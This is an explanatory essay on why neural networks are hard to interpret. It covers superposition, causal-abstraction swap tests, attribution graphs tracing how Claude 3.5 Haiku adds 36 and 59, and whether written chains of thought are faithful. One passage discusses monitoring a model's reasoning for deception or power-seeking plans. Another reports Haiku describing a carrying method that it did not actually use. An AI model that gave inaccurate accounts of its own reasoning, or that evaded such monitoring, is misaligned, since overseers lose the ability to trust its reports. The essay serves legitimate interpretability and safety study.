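# Why neural networks do not explain themselves, and whether reasoning in written steps can

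## What an explanation of a neural network would have to supply

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple calculations. The input might be the pixels of a photograph, the stones on a Go board or the words of a question, coded as numbers. These numbers pass through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. One common function, called ReLU, replaces any negative total with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer produces the output. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the output is a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next.

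Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training usually starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far the final output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers call training end-to-end when they use a single final score to adjust all the parts of a system together. The method works very well, and it produces a program that no person wrote. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out how such programs reach their answers. One proposal would avoid much of that work by having AI systems solve problems in explicit steps, each small enough to inspect, so that the record of the steps is the explanation.

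Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe every quantity inside a network exactly, repeat any run perfectly, and change any internal value at any moment. A biologist with comparable access would know every reaction in every cell of the body. Yet researchers usually cannot say why the network gave one answer and not another, a situation the Stanford AI Lab calls "something of a paradox". A list of every multiplication would be a correct account of where the output came from, but it would not help anyone who wants to know whether the network treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

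Suppose a network rejects a loan application and the applicant asks why. "Because these forty million products add up to 0.31" is true but not useful. A useful answer would be "Because of the two missed payments; without them you would have got the loan, and your postcode made no difference." This explanation is causal because it identifies what produced the decision and how the decision would change if something else changed. It can be checked with an intervention, which here means deleting the missed payments, leaving everything else the same, and running the network again.

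Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the stages of an explanation to match the stages inside the network. Researchers call an account faithful when it accurately describes what produced the answer. Correlation is not enough. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example, ice cream sales rise and fall with shark attacks, but neither explains the other. Matching the network's outputs is not enough either, because different processes can produce the same outputs. One program can multiply by looking answers up in a table and another by repeated addition, and both will give the same answer to any problem the table covers.

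Why does full access not deliver such an account? The literature offers three reasons, and they are different enough to need separate treatment.

### Parts with no role of their own

A car has a fuel pump because somebody wanted fuel pumped. End-to-end training gives the parts of a network no such job description. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) illustrates this with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. (Ought was a nonprofit lab that argued for judging AI systems by their steps and not only by their results.)

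MuZero uses three networks to learn Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given their rules. A representation network turns the current position into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns a new hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction network takes a hidden state and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. To pick a move, MuZero uses these networks together to search through a tree of predicted futures. A reader of this description would probably take the dynamics network for a model of the world, and the hidden state for a representation of the board a few moves later.

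Nothing in the training asks for that. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, ran the system five imagined moves ahead and minimised, in outline, this sum:

loss = Σₖ [ error in rewardₖ + error in valueₖ + error in policyₖ ] + a penalty on large weights

Here k counts the imagined moves, "value" is the estimate of who will win, and "policy" is the ranking of moves. The hidden state appears in none of the terms, so it can hold anything as long as the three predictions are accurate. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the system can invent its own internal rules. MuZero still matched its predecessor, AlphaZero, which DeepMind had given the real rules.

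MuZero need not model the world, but it may do so anyway. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained MuZero on five games with a decoder, an extra network trained to redraw the game from the hidden state. In Go on a small board and in Gomoku (five in a row), the redrawn boards stayed close to the real ones for the first few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. The Atari results were worse, and in Breakout the decoder could not find the ball even before any imagined moves. So for the board games, the hidden states did contain something like a board. But the decoder's errors also counted in the training, which pushes the hidden states towards being drawable. An ordinary MuZero lacks that pressure, so its hidden states may be less orderly. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found the learned model too inaccurate to predict values even for MuZero's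 own way of playing, although value is one of the three things MuZero is trained to predict.

Ought thinks the problem is general. If you start with parts that each do a meaningful job and tune them all together on the final score, the score will almost always go up, but the parts will drift away from their original jobs until nobody can interpret them individually.

### More features than neurons

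Researchers call a pattern of activity in a network a feature if it stands for something, such as "this number ends in 5". Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting a proposal by Jacqueline Harding, require more than a correlation between the pattern and what it stands for. The network must also use the pattern, so that erasing it lowers performance, and the pattern must be able to mislead the network, so that inserting it where it doesn't belong causes the corresponding mistake.

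Language models would be easier to explain if each feature had its own neuron, but that seems to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The paper's explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons. Each feature gets a direction in the space of neuron activity, and the directions overlap, which the paper calls superposition.

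The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and two neurons. Two neurons make a plane, so draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, the network adds their arrows. To read a feature back, it multiplies the neuron values by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, and sums the results. For two arrows of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. So when only A is active, the readings for B and C are both −0.5. ReLU then sets these negative readings to zero.

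| Active features | Neuron values | Readings of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are on, it recovers both at half strength. When all three are on, their arrows cancel, which gives the same result as when all three are off.

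Training would settle on this arrangement because, with ReLU, it gives a lower squared error than leaving out a feature. Without ReLU, each feature, when active alone, causes two false readings of −0.5, which give an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, or 1.5 for all three features. Giving A and B a neuron each and leaving out C gives a total error of only 1, since C then reads 0 where it should read 1. So a purely linear network does better to leave out C. ReLU sets the false readings to 0, so the overlapping arrangement has no error, while leaving out C still gives an error of 1.

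On the remaining inputs, two or three features are active at once. If each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, this happens in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in small trained networks with five features and two neurons. When features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

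The first neuron's value is A − 0.5B − 0.5C, so it rises with feature A and falls with B and C. A reading of −0.5 might mean B or C. We can read every neuron's value, but we learn little from any one of them alone. Larger networks can mix far more features in this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

It is less certain how widely the toy case applies. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability researchers were still asking, in their Transformer Circuits Thread, whether analysts can safely ignore the connections that exist only because features overlap. The answer may determine whether a person can ever analyse a whole network, not just a piece of its behaviour.

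### Too many causes to hold in mind

Even if a network's features were perfectly untangled, an explanation would still have to deal with the amount of computation. MuZero's dynamics network for Go has sixteen blocks, each with two layers that connect 256 planes of numbers to 256 others through 3-by-3 filters, which makes nearly 19 million weights. The network applies them at each of the board's 361 points, and it runs 800 times per move. That comes to more than five trillion multiplications for one move, and every one of them is among the move's causes. A person checking one per second would need about 170,000 years.

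Any explanation a person can read has to be far shorter than the process it describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think of explanation as a special kind of compression, since ordinary compression, such as zipping a file, doesn't help anyone understand the contents. They also quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but a safety guarantee needs a more precise one. Both leave out some details, and one has to check whether those details affected the network's answer.

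### Three claims that people run together

"Neural networks are black boxes" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that the network contains no understandable algorithm, only memorised cases and unreliable rules of thumb. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks are like this. No tool can help there, because there is no understandable algorithm to find. The MuZero example shows that training permits this outcome but not that it happens, and the readable Go boards are modest evidence against it.

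It can also mean that the network contains an algorithm that isn't readily visible. Superposition supports this reading. The three features in the example are orderly, and a person who knew the arrows could read them off at once, but not by looking at individual neurons. If this is the problem, the remedy is better tools, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which researchers recovered algorithms from trained networks.

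The third meaning is that tools can display the algorithm but people cannot follow it. The algorithm might simply be too long. Worse, it might use what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to the network's computation but which nobody can translate into human terms. Many unfamiliar concepts would not be alien in this sense, since people can learn new ones with effort and a good teacher. Explanatory optimism is the hope that people can understand everything important in a network, given time, memory aids and concise explanations. A weaker version is the hope that they can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either version is true, but they do argue that if even the weaker one is false, interpretability cannot achieve its goals.

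Which of these claims are true can vary between networks, and between tasks for the same network. Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the others.

### Reading a finished network or building a readable one

One response is to study the trained network as it is. In an approach called causal abstraction, researchers guess at an algorithm the network might be following, then test the guess by intervening on the network. It is hard to know where to look because the parts of an algorithm could match the parts of a large network in what the Stanford AI Lab calls "astronomically" many ways.

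The other response is to build models that people can read in the first place. Cynthia Rudin argues for this in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Other methods make a network only partly readable. The Stanford AI Lab describes training a network to do its task while keeping chosen quantities in chosen places. The decoder that Guei and colleagues added to MuZero goes less far. The version with the decoder played Go slightly better than the version without it and scored slightly worse at Breakout.

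Reasoning in written steps belongs with the building approach, but the networks stay opaque, and only what passes between one step and the next has to be readable. This shortens the stretch of work that a reader has to take on trust. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind system, was partly readable in a similar way. *limits to legibility* observes that a person can follow AlphaGo's search through possible moves step by step, but cannot follow the neural network's judgement of a position.

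### The proposal to reason in written steps

Language models made the idea much more widely usable because their steps can be ordinary sentences. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate conclusions that a model writes before its answer, in the same text. If asked when a train arrives that leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes, the model might write that two hours after 9:40 is 11:40, and that another 35 minutes makes it 12:15. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, usually by rewarding good final results, to write long chains of thought before they answer.

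In an August 2022 post, Tamera Lanham proposed using a language model's written reasoning for oversight. The model would think aloud, and people or other programs would check its reasoning for problems such as deception or plans to gain power before anyone acted on the answer. This works only if the text is the model's real reasoning. In a comment on the post, Ought listed three conditions the text would have to meet to count as real.

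The steps must be *legible*, meaning that a person can read them; *complete*, meaning that they leave out nothing that mattered; and *causally responsible*, meaning that they produce the conclusion. The train example shows how to test the last condition. We change 11:40 to 10:40 in the model's text and let it continue. If it now answers 11:15, the step affected the answer. If it still answers 12:15, either the answer came from somewhere else or the model corrected the mistake, which is one reason such tests are harder to interpret than they look. Steps can also be responsible for an answer but incomplete, if something the text leaves out affected the answer too. Faithful steps must be both complete and causally responsible, and a legible text may be neither.

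A chain of thought guarantees none of this, partly because the model's context, the text available to it at each step, ordinarily includes the original question as well as everything written since. The model can therefore work out its final answer directly from the question, without using the steps in between. People do something similar when they decide first and find their reasons afterwards. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) concludes that the chains current methods produce are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability".

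There is reason to expect a model's written steps to matter more on hard problems. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many operations in sequence before it must produce the next word. A calculation that needs more stages has to store its intermediate results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk from November 2025, makes the strong form of the claim, that on sufficiently difficult tasks these models must use a legible chain of thought as working memory. If so, whether the steps matter depends on how hard the problem is for that particular model, and a stronger model will need them for fewer problems. Lanham suggested giving the model fewer layers so that it has to rely on the text.

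Ought preferred to control the context by giving each step only the material it needs and withholding the wider problem. A step then can't skip ahead to the wanted conclusion, because nothing in its context indicates what that conclusion is. This approach is called factored cognition, and it began as an idea about people solving problems in small pieces. Information from one step can reach the next only through the written record, and Ought saw this as a way to enforce both completeness and causal responsibility.

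It may also make the answers worse. Many good judgements are easier to make than to put into words, and a system that can pass along only what it writes down can't use whatever it leaves out. So Ought also required the system to be competitive, with results at least as good as those of end-to-end systems. Computer vision and language processing both started with more structured systems, but end-to-end networks worked much better and replaced them. In 2022 Ought admitted that nobody knew how to make structured systems match end-to-end ones on the standard tests.

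## Testing whether a network follows an algorithm a person can state

Suppose engineers have trained a small network to add three numbers, a, b and c, and it never makes a mistake. It might add a and b first and then c, start with b and c, or combine all three at once. Its answers would be the same in each case, so they can't show which method it uses.

Causal abstraction, which the previous section mentioned briefly, is a way of finding out. Researchers write the suspected algorithm as a few variables and rules:

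S = a + b
output = S + c

They then choose a part of the network that might play the role of S. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the algorithm's variables always has the same effects as making the corresponding changes to the matching parts of the network.

### One swap, worked through

The usual change is a swap, called an interchange intervention. It needs a base input, whose run we change, and a source input, which supplies the replacement. For example, the base could be (1, 2, 3) and the source could be (4, 5, 6).

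In the algorithm, the base gives S = 3 and an output of 6. The source gives S = 9 and an output of 15. If we rerun the base with S set to 9, c is still 3, so the output is 12.

Now we do the same to the network. We run it on the source and record the activity of the part that supposedly holds S. Then we run it on the base, overwrite that part with the recording, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 12. We copy the activity because nobody knows in advance how the network encodes a 9, but whatever the encoding is, the network produced it when it received 4 and 5.

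An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Each number in this source is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so a part holding b + c would also give 12 (5 + 6 + 1), and so would a part holding a + c. A less regular source separates them:

| What the swapped part holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (3, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
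| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps with varied inputs. Their score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps in which the network's output equals the algorithm's prediction. If the two agree on every possible swap, the chosen part has the same effects in the network as S has in the algorithm. A low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong, or that it is right but the researchers picked the wrong part. The Stanford AI Lab points out that a network can get every ordinary test question right and still score badly on this measure, because it reaches its answers in a different way.

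### Finding the matching part

S may not have a neuron of its own, for the same reason that features overlap. Imagine a layer with two neurons:

n₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c
n₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c

The next layer computes −0.2n₁ + 1.4n₂, which equals S + c. Swapping n₁ alone gives 5.76 and swapping n₂ alone gives 15.24, so a researcher who tried one neuron at a time would reject the hypothesis. But S equals 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ and c equals −0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂, so computing them amounts to rotating the layer's axes. If we rotate, replace S = 3 with S = 9, leave c alone and rotate back, the neurons become 3 and 9, and the output is 12.

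Here we know the angle, but in a real layer, with hundreds or thousands of neurons, a computer has to search for it. The standard method, distributed alignment search, starts with an arbitrary rotation, treats a few of the new axes as S, makes swaps along them, and adjusts the rotation step by step until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the search as training only the matching, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. The explanation therefore does not reduce the network's performance. Researchers then score the matching on pairs of inputs left out of the search.

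### Results on language models

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI. They trained it further until it could perfectly add three numbers, a, b and c, each between 1 and 10. Then they searched each layer for each number, the sum of each pair, and the total, allowing 256 dimensions for each.

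Up to layer 4, the searches found the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they found only the total. In between, a + b scored better than b + c or a + c, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so a is available when it processes b but c is not. But even a + b was only partly accurate, so "a + b first, then c" was the best of the three orders but still not a true description of the network. Pîslar and colleagues think that a layer holds different quantities for different inputs, and they propose combining several algorithms, each for the inputs it fits. The more inputs the combined account has to cover, the less accurate it becomes.

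The total scored perfectly in every layer, even the early ones, where the network had not yet added anything. This happened because the 256 dimensions had room for all three numbers, and copying all three from the source produces the source's total. A perfect score is therefore little evidence that a network follows an algorithm if the algorithm has no real intermediate step.

A more informative result concerns a skill that a model learned in ordinary training. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It gets 82 percent of the month questions right when the gap is a year or less. The model represents the months as points on a circle, so it might find the answer by moving six places round from August. Or it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert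 14 to February.

Only the second algorithm involves a 14, so swapping activity between tasks can distinguish the two. The team copied activity from month questions into plain addition prompts. The model then gave the sum that the second algorithm predicts in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and it never gave a month. In the other direction, copying activity from "6+8=" into a month question produced February about as reliably as the model normally answers month questions. The team had run its searches on each task separately, so the swaps were a real test of the hypothesis.

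The swaps also showed where some of the model's mistakes occurred. When the model gave the wrong month for a question such as "twenty months after October", a swap into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 percent of cases. So on many of these questions, the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the same part of the layer left it at 86 percent. This is a good causal explanation of the addition, but the team did not work out the other half of the process, which is how the model turns 14 into February. They also do not assume that other models use the same method.

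### Several algorithms can pass

The first main objection is that more than one algorithm may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues call this a problem of identifiability, the statistical term for whether the evidence permits only one answer.

Researchers trained a tiny network, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether either "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" is true. The network was small enough for the researchers to try every group of neurons. They tested two candidate algorithms, and both got perfect scores, fitting the network in a total of 159 different ways.

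Working in the opposite direction did not help. The team looked for pieces of the network that could compute XOR on their own and found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The problem worsened as the layers grew from two neurons to five, with the median number of perfect matchings rising from 8 to about 3,700.

It is hard to say how much this matters for language models. XOR has only four inputs, which allows just sixteen pairs of base and source, ignoring the small random noise the team added. This gives a wrong algorithm few chances to fail, just as three different hypotheses about the adder all predict 12 for the source (4, 5, 6). Richer tasks should rule out more explanations, and the number did fall when the team trained a network on up to four logic functions at once. But real models are vastly larger, which should allow more explanations. Méloux and colleagues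 think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

They also ask whether we need a single explanation. If two algorithms each let us predict and control what the network does, perhaps either will do. That seems reasonable for a behaviour that the tests cover completely, but less so if the network will meet new inputs, where the two algorithms may make different predictions about its inner workings.

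### A flexible matching can do the work itself

The other objection concerns the matching. Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations, which assume that the network stores each quantity along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some networks store quantities in more complicated ways, so it would seem natural to let the search bend the space as well as rotate it.

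Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the matching between network and algorithm can bend without limit, every network matches every algorithm for its task. The proof requires fairly mild conditions, mainly that different inputs produce different activity in every layer, that every layer has some pattern of activity leading to each possible output, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables, and that it performs the task correctly. An unlimited matching can then, in effect, carry out the algorithm itself, with almost no contribution from the network. It can identify the inputs from the activity they produce, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and write in activity that produces that answer.

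The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. One was a small network for judging whether the objects in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. While the network's weights were still random, a flexible matching scored over 80 percent on a yes-or-no question.

The team also used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm chooses the answer based on the order in which the names appear. Of the models the team tested, only the larger ones learned the task, but the flexible matching was perfect on untrained models of every size. In the largest model, it was nearly perfect from the start of training, although the model only began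 to learn the task at around step 3,000.

A score of 100 percent is therefore evidence of an algorithm only if we know how much freedom the matching had. Two other findings in the same paper suggest a way to address this problem. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for the search and another for the test, the flexible matching failed. Matchings limited to rotations did not fit the untrained models, and the scores of these matchings rose roughly as the largest model's real ability did, although they sometimes exceeded it.

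### Restricting the matching

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical object runs any program if we are loose enough about what counts as running one.

Their reply depends on what we want from an explanation. If we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour, they are inclined to accept even a contorted matching, since it still identifies internal changes that would alter the output in predictable ways. But usually we have seen only a small sample of what a system does and want to predict the rest. Geiger and colleagues describe a child who can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces are alike in the same way. If we explain this by saying that the child has learned a general algorithm, the child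 should also succeed with arrows, and failure would show that the explanation was wrong or too broad.

For this to work in a network, a new input has to produce the right value in the matched part, which is unlikely unless the matching follows the way the network stores information. Searching only for linear matchings, which can rotate and stretch the space but not bend it, is a plausible way to find one that does. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. It found that causal variables inside language models predicted whether the models would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input better than features chosen without regard to cause. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear matchings because it argues that non-linear ones make a successful match less meaningful.

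Linear matchings can go wrong too. Suppose a layer of our adder has already computed the total and holds it in one neuron, while a second neuron holds a + b − c, which the rest of the network doesn't use. Half the sum of the two neurons is a + b, and half their difference is c, so a search that rotates the axes by 45 degrees will find a + b. In our example, the swap changes the neurons from 6 and 0 to 12 and 6, and the network outputs 12. Every other swap also works. The test therefore gives "a + b first, then c" a perfect score, even though the layer has already finished adding and the match relies on a neuron that plays no part in the answer. If the idle neuron held b + c − a instead, "b + c first" would pass.

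Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested whether the model adds two-digit numbers by the school method, carrying a 1 when the units add up to more than 9. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The team could not find a carry using rotations alone, but could with a slightly more flexible linear matching. When they deleted the two dimensions that supposedly held the carry, accuracy on addition only fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model hardly relies on those dimensions to add, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

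Swaps can show that a part of the network is able to control the answer, and deleting the part helps to show whether the network normally relies on it. The 28 addition neurons passed both tests, but the carry passed only the swaps. A convincing case also needs tight limits on how the algorithm's steps can be matched to parts of the network, and the match must hold on inputs unlike those used to find it.

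### What swaps can tell us about black boxes

The first of the three meanings of "neural networks are black boxes" in the previous section was that the networks contain no understandable algorithm. This now looks false for Llama's month questions, at least for the addition step. It is less clear for GPT-2's three-number sums, because no single order of adding describes the middle layers. A high score alone is not enough to refute the claim, because flexible matchings scored just as well on untrained networks, which had no algorithm for the task.

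The evidence best supports the claim that an algorithm exists but isn't readily visible. In the months result, for example, the circle was the obvious thing to look at, but it suggested the wrong method. Researchers needed swaps to show that the model was adding ordinary numbers.

Swaps provide very little evidence about the third claim, that people could not follow the algorithm even if tools displayed it, because the test starts from an algorithm that somebody has already written down. An algorithm built from concepts that no person has would never be among the candidates. If every candidate scored badly, we could not tell whether the network had no algorithm, one that nobody had guessed, or one that nobody could understand.

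## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a method called attribution graphs. Researchers use it to trace how a model reached one answer to one prompt, then try to name the steps, so they don't have to guess the algorithm in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. One of their prompts was "calc: 36+59=". Haiku answers 95, but apparently not by the method taught in school.

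### How to make an attribution graph

Haiku has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information between word positions in the text. MLP layers contain the neurons and process the information that arrives at each position. Because features overlap in these neurons, the team first builds a more readable substitute for them.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the substitute, a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. It receives what the neurons receive and learns to produce what they produce, but with units of its own, each of which should capture a single feature. Training minimises, in outline, this sum:

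loss = Σ over layers [ squared error in copying the layer's output ] + a penalty on active features

The version for Haiku has 30 million features, but the penalty keeps only about a hundred active at any one position. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, usually text excerpts. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid. A feature for "the sum is near 92" would appear as a diagonal band.

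The substitute copies Haiku imperfectly, so for each prompt the team makes two repairs. Wherever the copy differs from the original, they add the difference back in as an "error node", a correction that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention layers to move information exactly as they did in Haiku's own run. The result now matches Haiku's output on that prompt, and every link between two features has become a simple multiplication:

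link from s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

A feature adds up the contributions from its incoming links and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature for "6 + 9" has an activity of 2, and its link to the feature for "ends in 5" has a weight of 0.6. It contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If everything else contributes −0.2, the total is 1, and we know exactly what produced it.

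Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A program therefore prunes the graph, deleting the features and links that least influence the answer. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand until the diagram fits on a page.

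The diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the team intervenes on Haiku itself. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the diagram contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered Sacramento.

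Some of these checks are weaker than they look. Lindsey and colleagues hold the early layers at their altered values during an intervention, which guarantees that certain effects inside the model will agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's answers.

### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, one set of features estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit.

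| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Both numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The labels in the middle column don't sum exactly because each feature responds to a range of numbers. Each path raises the probability of the answers that fit it, and 95 fits both. The closest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away, so the estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer.

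The rough path can't be too rough, though. If it tracked only the tens digits, thirty-something plus fifty-something could be anything from 80 to 98, and both 85 and 95 would remain possible. In the school method, the carried 1 rules out 85. Haiku's rough path can rule it out without a carry because it tracks size more finely than the tens digits do, and treats 59 as something close to 60.

The step from "6 and 9" to "5" works like an entry in a memorised table. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in texts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where Haiku had to predict the minute a measurement ended. The measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the likely answer was 45.

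The "6 + 9" feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's year, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the team replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", Haiku changed the year to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps to produce the last digit, even well outside ordinary arithmetic. The team could not say how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition.

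But the swap doesn't show whether Haiku carries. Both 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 carry a 1, so the school method would also give 1998. Swapping in a feature for "1 + 2" would be a better test. With no carry, the school method would give 1983, whereas a model that kept its separate estimate of the sum's size would give 1993. The evidence that Haiku uses two paths instead of carrying comes mainly from the graph.

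### Haiku's own description

The team also asked Haiku for the sum in conversation, then asked how it had got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. When the team traced how Haiku produced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

Haiku's description is partly right, since the 6 and the 9 do determine the final 5. But the carry and the sum of the tens don't appear in the graph, and Haiku left out the estimate of size. By Ought's three conditions, the description is legible but incomplete, and it can't be causally responsible for the 95, because Haiku wrote the 95 first.

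That last point limits what the mismatch proves. It shows that a model can give a fluent, mathematically correct method that does not describe how it reached its answer, and that a person reading only the text would have no way to notice. It does not show that steps written *before* an answer have no effect on it. If Haiku had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it could have read those words back and used them. Finding out whether models do use such steps takes separate tests, although the same study found cases where the model used them and cases where it did not.

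Lindsey and colleagues point out that Haiku learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. It learned to add because training rewarded it for predicting the right number, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. It can therefore describe the school method without any access to the method it uses, so the mismatch between the two is not evidence of lying.

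The graph also doesn't show that Haiku never carries, since it covers only one sum and may leave things out. Sutter and colleagues failed to find a carry that Llama relied on, which is some evidence against carrying, but Llama is a different model.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The addition study is therefore good evidence that researchers can sometimes recover an unexpected method, but poor evidence of how often they can.

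Some of the loss comes from the substitute network. When Ameisen and colleagues ran substitutes for an 18-layer test model without the error corrections, the largest one picked the same next word as the model in 50 percent of cases. The test was fairly hard, because they used only words that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. In a graph, the error nodes close this gap by adding numbers that have no interpretation, so a graph with large error nodes leaves part of the answer unexplained.

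The substitute may also replace a long chain of steps in Haiku with a shorter one, because its features can write to any later layer and training penalises active features. An analyst would then see a simpler mechanism than the one Haiku uses.

The method also freezes attention, so the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why. When Haiku completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small", the graph left out one of the crucial interactions, which worked by changing where the model attended. Graphs also contain only features that were active, which makes it hard to use them to explain why something didn't happen, such as a refusal that should have come sooner.

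Like swap tests, attribution graphs leave the model's performance unchanged. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs, with software for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which are much smaller than the leading models.

### Reading activity as words

Anthropic's later work mostly tries to describe a model's internal activity directly in words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the same team, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. It measures what a small change in a layer's activity does, on average, to the words a model will produce, either immediately or later in the text. The average runs over many positions in a thousand prompts:

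J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activity by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the activity disposes the model to say. Averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to talk about, not just what it is about to say in one context. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the reply.

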